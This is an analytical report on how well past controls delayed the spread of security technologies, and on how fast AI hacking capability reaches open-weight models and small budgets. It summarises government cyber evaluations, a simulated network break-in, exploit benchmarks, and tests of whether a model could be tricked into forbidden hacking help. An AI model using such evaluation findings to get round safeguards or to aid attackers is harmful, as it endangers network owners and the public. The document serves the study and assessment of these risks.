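Foreign companies willingly supplied stronger encryption. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with ciphers stronger than DES. They also describe Brokat, a German company that won half of the European internet banking market within about four years, partly by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. An American lobby group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part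 of the survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. A 1996 government study that Hoffman and colleagues quote found that American software still dominated world markets.

US export rules hardly delayed anyone who was determined to have strong encryption. Philip Zimmermann's free email program PGP used keys far longer than the rules permitted, and MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which the government did not challenge. The rules did delay people who used whatever encryption came with their software, until the government dropped most of the restrictions on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept a review of products before sale and a licensing process for strong encryption sold to foreign governments and armed forces. Later that year, according to Koops's *Crypto Law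 Survey*, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate such controls, lifted their own limit on key length for mass-market products.

The 40-bit deal caused a delay of at most eight years, from 1992 to 2000. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the high initial cost. Encrypted pages did not make up the majority of web traffic until about 2017, which supports their view. If the export rules had been the main obstacle, the change should have come much sooner.

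The weak ciphers also remained available after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites would still accept export-grade keys from the 1990s, and that breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing. Individuals could therefore afford to exploit a weakness meant to help intelligence agencies.

### Satellite pictures

Only superpowers could once photograph another country's territory from orbit. In the 1960s, photographs from American spy satellites showed objects less than a metre across. The first commercial satellite with a resolution of about one metre, meaning that each pixel covers about a metre of ground, was Ikonos, which an American company launched in September 1999. Most of the delay of more than 30 years came from the cost of building and launching satellites. The US government did not start licensing commercial satellites this sharp until 1994, after Russia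 had started selling two-metre pictures from its own spy satellites.

The later American limits on image resolution are easier to judge, because the companies already had the cameras. From September 2008 the satellite GeoEye-1 could take pictures at 41 centimetres, but its owner had to reduce them to 50 before selling them to ordinary customers. The government relaxed the limit to 25 centimetres in June 2014, so the rule kept sharper pictures from those customers for almost six years. This is the most precise measurement available for any of these controls. Foreign competitors didn't undermine the rule during that time, as the European company Airbus launched its first 30-centimetre satellites only in 2021. American companies had lobbied for the looser limit to stay ahead of such rivals.

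Foreign satellite images made a special US limit on images of Israel ineffective. American companies could not sell images with a resolution finer than two metres, but from about 2012 anyone could buy French images at 50 centimetres. The US government relaxed the limit to 40 centimetres in July 2020. New licensing rules that took effect the same month place few restrictions on American companies' images if customers could get similar ones elsewhere.

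Governments can also control when satellite pictures appear. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the American company Planet Labs delayed its pictures of the Middle East by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (The American Bazaar, 2026). On 4 April it began withholding them indefinitely, including pictures taken since 9 March. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the company was responding to a government request to all suppliers. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (KeepTrack, 2026) emphasises that the request was not an order. Another American supplier, Vantor, told Reuters that nobody had contacted it, but it was already applying its own restrictions to parts of the region.

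A request could work so quickly because few companies own such satellites. Even a short delay makes a picture much less useful for attacking a moving ship or aircraft, but a two-week-old picture can still show where a building is. Shakil notes that some specialists think Iran could be getting commercial pictures through America's adversaries, and no public evidence shows how many pictures it lost access to. The restriction may have hurt journalists more than Iran, because they have fewer alternatives. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) describes the pictures as one of the few tools that news organisations had for verifying strikes.

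### Rules on spyware

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control exports of the systems that customers use to install and operate spyware. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The Wassenaar countries added exemptions in 2017, and the American rule did not take effect until March 2022.

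European countries applied the controls sooner, with mixed results. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence and withdrew it in 2016, the year after the company's files were leaked. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher, which had already gone out of business, with supplying Turkey without a licence. Israel, where NSO is based, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it has its own licensing system, and its defence ministry approved NSO's sales. Licensing also relies on sellers applying for a licence, which Peter Williams did not do when he sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker.

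The United States took more direct action in November 2021 by putting NSO on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. The next year NSO laid off about 100 employees, its chief executive stepped down, and the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks about buying its technology after the White House objected. The listing probably contributed to these troubles, but NSO also had heavy debts, and WhatsApp and Apple were suing it. Its competitors remained in business, and security companies were still finding Pegasus on phones in 2026. There is no good evidence that the listing reduced the number of people governments spied on.

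### Protecting government machines

A government can make targets harder to attack instead of restricting attackers. The US Army's first attempt protected too small an area. After Bell's engineers read its messages from 80 feet away, the Signal Corps told commanders to control an area about 100 feet in diameter, which reaches only 50 feet from the centre. A later policy required 200 feet in every direction. The NSA's historian calls that figure "quite arbitrary", because it was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could maintain. A station that couldn't maintain it could run at least ten teletypewriters at once, in the hope that their signals would hide one another. Van Eck later found that this did not work for a roomful of computer screens, because each one radiated most strongly at its own frequencies.

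Shielding was more effective but expensive. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, put the Defense Department's costs at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The armed services sometimes bought protection without checking whether they needed it or processed secrets without any assessment.

Eight years later, a government commission concluded in *Redefining Security* (chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*) that much of the spending inside the United States had been unnecessary. Shielded computers normally cost twice as much as ordinary ones. At one aerospace company, protection doubled the price of a renovation to $3 million, only to keep two American programmes from picking up each other's signals. The commission thought a foreign government was unlikely to risk such an operation on American soil, because it took expertise, time and a position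 close to the target. It recommended using the protection domestically only in response to a specific threat.

It is impossible to tell whether the shielding worked. If nobody read an American government screen from the street, the shielding may have stopped attackers, or nobody may have tried. Some agencies told the commission that the precautions themselves discouraged attempts. An absence of attacks could therefore justify either keeping the programme or ending it.

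### Replacing the standard

Changing a cipher is cheaper than wrapping every computer in metal, because the new cipher can come with the next generation of products. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to succeed DES through an open international competition and published it in November 2001. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows 2^72 (nearly five billion trillion) times as many possible keys as DES. If the price of searching halves every 2.2 years, as it did between the two DES machines, and nobody discovers a shortcut through the cipher, it will take about 160 years for an AES key to become as cheap to find as a DES key was at the start. No other control in the record raised attackers' costs nearly as much.

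AES came late, more than three years after a private group had broken DES with its own machine, and the government withdrew DES as a standard only in 2005. AES also does not protect messages that somebody had already recorded under DES, or organisations that never switch, such as those still using the old Windows login system.

Phone networks have taken even longer. Third-generation networks, which a simple fake mast can't imitate, opened in 2001, but most phones will still fall back to 2G. AT&T switched off its American 2G network at the beginning of 2017. British operators have until 2033 to do the same, so a fake mast in the boot of a car could still reach Londoners in 2025. Operators have reason to wait because old alarms and electricity meters still use 2G, but the people who receive the fraudulent messages had no say in the decision. Since 2021, Android phones have increasingly offered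 a setting that turns 2G off, although only people who know about the problem are likely to use it.

For software flaws, automatic updates are the closest equivalent to a new standard. Google's Chrome browser has updated itself without requiring users' approval since its release in 2008. In 2009 the researchers Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei found that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within three weeks, compared with 24% for Opera, whose users had to install it themselves. Chrome's method almost closed the patch gap, which lasted at least 59 days for WannaCry's victims. Automatic updates don't help against flaws the software maker doesn't know about, and they are harder to use in hospitals, where an update may stop a scanner from working and the manufacturer may have to approve it first.

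### Who pays for protection?

Protection came late when the people who would have paid for it were not the ones at risk. Mobile operators in the 1990s could have encrypted analogue calls, and members of Congress asked the industry's representative why they had not. Encryption would have cost the operators money, but eavesdropping harmed only their customers, who rarely found out about it.

Computer screens are an even better example. Van Eck estimated in 1985 that a device for scrambling the order in which a screen drew its lines would cost about $20 per terminal. Full shielding might double or triple the price of the screen. The scrambling device would have stopped an eavesdropper with an ordinary television, though Van Eck had an interest in promoting it because he had applied for patents on the idea. Twenty years later, Kuhn found that civilian manufacturers still largely ignored the problem,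 except in chips for smartcards. Banks and other companies that issue these cards can lose money when someone copies them, so they have a reason to demand protection.

Manufacturers limit stray radio noise because most industrial countries require it by law to protect radio and television reception. Kuhn explains that these limits don't protect secrets because regulators set them to keep the noise well below the strength of a broadcast, while an eavesdropper can use a much weaker signal in a quiet part of the spectrum. None of the screens van Eck tested exceeded the limits proposed at the time, yet he could read them from 50 metres away. Victims of eavesdropping don't notice it, so they don't complain to the authorities as people do when their television flickers.

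In March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown wrote to Congress's auditors, asking them to investigate side channels for the first time in nearly 40 years (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). They wrote that the government had neither warned the public nor required makers of phones and computers to build in protection. In a press release, Brown's office accused the government of having known about the threat for years and failed to act (Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown, 2026).

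The Congressional Research Service memorandum that came with the letter supports only part of this. The Service found no federal law that deals comprehensively with the problem in consumer goods. Two agencies have powers that might cover some of it, but Congress did not write those powers with side channels in mind. The Service also found no uniform policy for the government's own machines. The claim that nobody had warned the public appears only in the letter. In fact, a public 2001 federal standard for encryption products described the attack, though consumers were unlikely to read it, and its 2019 replacement left the subject out.

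The memorandum is also much less alarming than the letter. It says that the equipment is easy to get, but that less is known about how much skill an attacker needs or how well laboratory demonstrations work in practice. It adds that attackers seldom need other methods because ordinary hacking succeeds so often. Wyden and Brown are right that consumers have been left without protection, but they cite no consumer harmed by this. A warning and a few cheap precautions would be easier to justify than shielding every laptop.

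### When did controls work?

| Control | What it delayed | How long | What defeated or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of TEMPEST | Public knowledge of the risk | At most 42 years | About two years of outside research |
| Scanner ban, 1992 | Casual listening to analogue calls | Until digital phones replaced them | Simple alterations |
| Encryption export rules | Strong encryption in popular American software | At most eight years after the 1992 deal | Foreign products and free software |
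| 50-centimetre limit on satellite pictures | Sale of sharper American pictures | Almost six years | Nothing; the government relaxed it |
| Spyware export rules, 2013 | No measurable delay | – | Slow adoption, licensed sales and theft |
| Listing of NSO, 2021 | One company's business | – | Other suppliers |
| Shielding and controlled zones | Perhaps eavesdropping on government machines | Unknown | High cost |
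| AES | Finding keys by trying them all | About 160 years, at past rates | Systems that still use DES |
| Newer phone networks | Interception with fake masts | Until attackers learned to force phones back to 2G | Operators keeping 2G running |
| Automatic updates | Reuse of known exploits | Permanent for each fixed flaw | New flaws and machines that don't update |

Restrictions on supply worked best when there were few suppliers and the equipment had no easy substitute. A satellite company needs a licence, a rocket and several years, and its government knows where it is. The scanner ban covered a mass-market product that dealers could alter, and ordinary phones could later do the same job. Spyware is even harder to control because it is easy to copy. A restriction could cause a delay without covering every country. The 50-centimetre limit applied only to American companies, but for several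 years only they had better cameras to sell.

Protection worked best when one organisation could change a standard and everyone else would eventually buy products that followed it. This worked regardless of who the attacker was, but it took a long time, and restricting supply could help in the meantime. The scanner ban was a weak law, but it only had to discourage listeners until digital phones arrived. The encryption rules, by contrast, delayed the replacement of weak ciphers while the price of breaking them kept falling.

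These comparisons have a bias that is hard to remove. Governments tend to give up a control when it has stopped working, so the end of a control can be a result of a technique's spread rather than its cause. The American rules of 2020, for example, relax the limits on a satellite picture when customers can already buy a similar one elsewhere. Somebody who saw only the dates might conclude that lifting the limits had released the pictures. The scanner ban, on the other hand, could look ineffective even if it worked. Congress passed it in 1992, when mobile phones were becoming popular, so the number of people listening in on calls might have risen afterward even if the ban had stopped most of those who would have tried.

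## How fast does the price of a given AI capability fall?

The price of finding a DES key fell by about 27% a year between 1998 and 2006, roughly as fast as chips were improving. The price of a given AI capability has fallen much faster because, as well as using better chips, developers have learned to train and run equally capable models with less computing. Researchers have only rough estimates of how fast chips, training efficiency and running costs are improving, and the uncertainty about training matters most.

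### Chips

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, which matches the two-year doubling that Pilz and colleagues give. Chips that calculate with shorter, less precise numbers have provided up to another tenfold gain, but designers can't keep shortening the numbers forever. These figures rest on data several years old, so the pace in 2026 may be different.

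Gundlach and colleagues also put the 2021 price of computing at about $1 for 10^17 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Researchers usually give the sizes of training runs in operations, so those sizes can be converted into rough dollar amounts at this price.

### Training methods

Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model to a given standard. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that a bit of a misnomer because the term also covers better training data.

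Image recognition has the longest record. Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that matching a leading 2012 program took 44 times less computing by 2019. Moore's law would have made chips only 11 times better over the same period. The two gains multiply, so prices can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Its price fell by a factor of about 200 in four years, or 3.8 a year, with chips accounting for a factor of 1.4 a year.

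For language models, the best-known recent estimate is about sixfold a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, they used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra computing adds when the methods stay the same. The models within each family differed in size but shared a training recipe.

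On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by one. Better methods alone added 0.297 points a year at the frontier, as much as multiplying training compute by about 6 (0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 ≈ 6).

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. The two older families give fourfold and fivefold improvements a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When they followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones, they found a ninefold improvement a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

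The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes an even higher figure for developers matching an existing model. A commenter objected that some of its starting models were unusually inefficient, so later ones could easily improve on them. This seems a good reason not to use 60 as a general rate.

People with small budgets may see much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain was a factor of about 44, or only 1.9 per year. The largest training runs in the study used 10^19 operations, which would cost about $100 at the 2021 price.

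The size of training runs probably explains part of the difference. Patel and Han argue that many new designs mainly made very large runs possible, which doesn't help someone doing a small one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also describes improvements that help little or even hurt in small runs but become more valuable as runs grow. Patel and Han's experiment was also limited to published methods, the first stage of training and fairly easy tests, so 1.9 does not directly contradict the estimate of six.

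### What Anthropic disclosed

Leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. But on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

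If chips have improved 1.4-fold a year since 2021, 10^26 operations now cost about $190 million. The true costs are lower, in many cases considerably, but still far more than an individual could pay. The strongest models may also have cost more. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that the news would make the spread of AI harder to slow, and another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" of the models.

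The cost of one training run also leaves out the research behind it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the statement, reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need so much of it for experiments and producing training data. Somebody who learned Anthropic's methods could skip most of the experiments, but the company has not published those methods. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, even other large companies don't have all of its methods.

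So the disclosure could be good or bad news for small developers. Anyone can buy a cheaper chip, but a better method reaches outsiders only if someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues combine chips and methods into "compute efficiency", the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. In their notation, an investment i buys f_h(i) operations, which produce performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time.

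If compute efficiency rises tenfold, a model that used to cost $1 million to train costs $100,000, so more people can afford it. This is called the access effect. A company that still spends $1 million gets a model that would previously have cost $10 million, which is the performance effect. A laboratory that spends $100 million gets one that would have cost $1 billion, and perhaps nobody has trained a model that good before.

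Large investors can keep their lead while older capabilities spread. By the time a small company can train a model with some dangerous capability, the laboratory that had it first may already have a more dangerous one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before others catch up the "critical period". They expect it to be short, and suggest that leading developers use it to warn governments and build defences with their stronger models.

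The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and everyone benefits equally from new methods. Dropping these assumptions mostly favours the leaders. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. It described GPT-2's design and training in detail but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's. Frontier models have also been improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

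Leaders lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves accuracy, and anyone can match the best programs.

### Do small developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, think something like this ceiling applies very widely. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A lower loss is better. If F is the number of operations used in training, their formula for the loss is

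L = 1,070 × F^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of computing removes the 1.7. Halving the rest takes nearly 90 times as much computing, so each further improvement takes far more computing than the last.

They then compare a leader with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both start at $1,000 and benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year, from an earlier study), but the leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. With these numbers, the gap in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending roughly $340 million on a model.

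Their real-world evidence is mixed. Among models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (units of text), the best came much closer to the overall leaders on a hard multiple-choice test. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from loss to capability. The loss in the formula comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a long second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. According to figures from Kaplan's statement, reproduced by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Two developers' models could therefore have nearly the same loss but very different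 capabilities.

Most of the same MIT group narrowed the claim a year later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by less than 5% as compute goes from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The length of task a model can complete grows much faster, so on this measure the leaders stay ahead as long as they keep outspending everyone else.

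The two kinds of measure can describe the same skill. A cheap model may become nearly as reliable as the best model at four-hour programming tasks, while the best model starts completing tasks that take a month. Similarly, the strongest chess programs are still improving, but one running on any budget smartphone can beat the world champion, which is enough for anyone who wants to beat a human.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this to misuse. Reproducing a known software flaw or automating a phishing campaign takes a certain level of ability, and more ability adds little, so they expect small developers to reach that level eventually. For other tasks, such as handling more targets or outwitting defenders who are responding, more ability may keep helping. Hacking phones can be either kind of task, since an old kit such as Coruna works on phones without the latest updates but not on fully updated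 ones.

This seems the best way to reconcile the two arguments. Pilz and colleagues already allow for ceilings, so the disagreement is mostly about how many important capabilities have one. Where convergence happens, it may be slow because the leaders pull further ahead at first, and secret methods would delay it more.

### How long until a budget is enough?

The rates can be turned into waiting times. If a model costs C to train today and the price falls by a factor r each year, it will cost C / r^t after t years. It fits a budget B when

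t = ln(C/B) / ln(r).

GPT-4 reportedly cost about $100 million to train. For a person with $10,000 to afford a training run of that size, the price has to fall by a factor of 10,000, whose natural logarithm is 9.21. The table multiplies each estimate for training methods by 1.4 to account for cheaper chips.

| Source of the decline | r | Years to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.4 | 27 |
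| Chips, plus methods in small runs (Patel and Han) | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Chips, plus methods at the rate Gundlach and colleagues use | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Chips, plus methods at the central rate of Ho and colleagues | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Chips, plus methods among the most efficient models (Ho and colleagues) | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| Chips, plus methods at the highest rate of Ho and colleagues | 70 | 2.2 |

The wait depends much more on whether methods are improving slowly or moderately than on whether they are improving fast or extremely fast. Doubling r from 1.4 to 2.8 shortens it by about 18 years, but doubling r from 35 to 70 shortens it by only five months. Budget size matters less than one might expect. At the central rate, somebody with $100,000 can afford the capability only 13 months before somebody with $10,000.

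If training costs fall at the central rate from GPT-4's release in 2023, a person could train an equally good model for $10,000 in 2027. At the rate from small runs, this would be possible in about 2032.

The later date deserves some weight. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve equally fast at every size of training run, but warn that progress might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. At the 2021 price of computing, runs of those sizes cost $100 million and $10,000, the same amounts as in this example. Training the model for $10,000 would depend on methods that work well in small runs, where Patel and Han found the slowest progress.

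A small developer, however, can take a shortcut called distillation, training a small model on a large one's answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because some of the computing behind them went into training the larger model. A developer who can use the larger model's answers doesn't have to pay for that computing again. For people training from scratch, four to ten years is a reasonable range, provided good methods keep becoming public.

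### When somebody else pays for the training

The formula doesn't apply to people who download an open-weight model, such as the Llama 2 models that Meta released in July 2023. For them, when a capability arrives depends on when a company publishes the model, which can't be predicted from the rate of price decline. Thieves could also release a model before its developer wanted to. The measured delays before open-weight models match closed ones are therefore a better guide than the table.

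The cost of running a model is also falling. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of running a model of a given ability falls ninefold each year, the slowest of several that Epoch AI published in 2025. They chose the slowest partly because competition between companies can make prices fall faster than the underlying costs. The ninefold rate already includes the effect of cheaper chips, so it should not be multiplied by 1.4. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 to run today will cost $100 in about two years.

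OpenAI's price for GPT-4's level of ability fell a hundredfold in 16 months. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens when it came out in March 2023. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at 60 cents per million. GPT-4o mini scores slightly higher than the original GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues.

The newest models became more expensive to use over the same period. In February 2025, OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, two and a half times GPT-4's original price. The price per token also understates the cost of models that reason at length before answering, because they produce many more tokens. In December 2024, o3 scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles that had been very hard for earlier models. Raising the score to 88% took 172 times as much computing.

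An attacker who only needs the capabilities of a two-year-old model benefits fully from falling prices, but one who needs the best model available, perhaps because the target's defenders are using it too, may have to pay more every year.

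## How long before an AI hacking capability can be run by anyone?

Few attackers will ever train their own model, so most have to wait until they can use someone else's. Access widens in three steps. First, the developer sells supervised access to a closed model. Some months later, another company usually publishes an open-weight model that is about as good and that anyone can run on rented servers. Eventually, a comparable model is small enough to run on a home computer.

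Measurements show that laboratories start selling access to a model about four to seven months after they finish training it. Models with published weights match a closed model about four to seven months after it goes on sale, and models that run on home computers match it after about six to twelve months. Published weights therefore reach the same level roughly 8 to 14 months after the closed model's training ends.

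### Paid access

A laboratory can use a model as soon as training ends, but customers must wait for its release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give two examples of this delay in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which they treat as the public counterpart to Mythos, 114 days after it finished training Mythos. The second figure assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. Two cases, one based on an assumed date, are weak evidence for a general rule.

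Customers also can't use all of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports tests of whether people could trick the new GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. The model refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky and monitors those accounts more closely. A persistent attacker might still get some help, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice them.

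### Published weights on rented servers

The most detailed measurement of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

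The testing began with 70 narrow tasks, each covering a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what an unfamiliar piece of software does. AISI considers 18 of the tasks suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

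The testers also used a simulated break-in called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its day.

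AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer range understates V4-Pro's lag on the simulated break-in, which was more than seven months. The older figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how comparable the two are.

The open-weight models were cheaper to use, sometimes by a large factor:

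| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One break-in attempt of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One break-in attempt of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |

The task prices cover only tasks that both models in the row solved every time. All the figures use the prices that developers advertise for running a model on their own servers, where they could in principle monitor the customer. Someone who wanted to avoid supervision would have to rent a server by the hour, whether or not they were using it, which could cost more. AISI used other providers for the open-weight models and warns that real costs may vary. Still, most people could afford even the highest price in the table.

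The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-run real one because it has no security software or defenders watching for intruders, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route for the attacker to follow. AISI treats this test as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long task. However, AISI thinks the results slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

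The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in the same month. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers, as an unsupervised user would. They judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

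However, GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind the best closed models of June and still be much less capable. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, scored 57%. AISI had tested both closed models by April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction for general ability. A lag measures how long ago the leading models were at the trailing model's level, so the gap in ability can be wide despite a short lag if the leaders have just made a large advance.

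### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish it as open weights by 27 July. When the two governments' institutes jointly tested the model, it finished all 32 steps of the simulated break-in in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI had reported the first success by any model, Mythos Preview, in April. By that measure, the open-weight model was between three and four months behind.

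Reliability took longer to spread. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 and the two most reliable finished six and seven times out of ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker with time to retry might accept a success rate of one in ten, but defenders of a real network could notice the failed attempts.

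Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the same summer but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. It beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no lag on that test, but it came behind both on ExploitBench. Z.ai had trained the model by having it practise hacking tasks, which may have helped it more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

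In October 2026, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. It is still useful against real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues used it to produce working browser exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why do the figures differ?

The published lags for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to nearly seven:

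| Tester | Test | Equally good closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | 32-step break-in | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

Some of this spread means very little. Testers measure the lag by finding the closed model that did about as well and counting back to its release date, so the lag can only take values that the release dates allow. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, so a slightly better score can shorten the lag by nearly two months.

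The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on a general index when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed.

This may explain why Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3 is at the top of AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open-weight model with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests they were counting back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by 21 August, so if it kept to the two-week delay, the weights had been out for at least six weeks. On AISI's method, the lag would then be five and a half months or less, so the estimates may not disagree.

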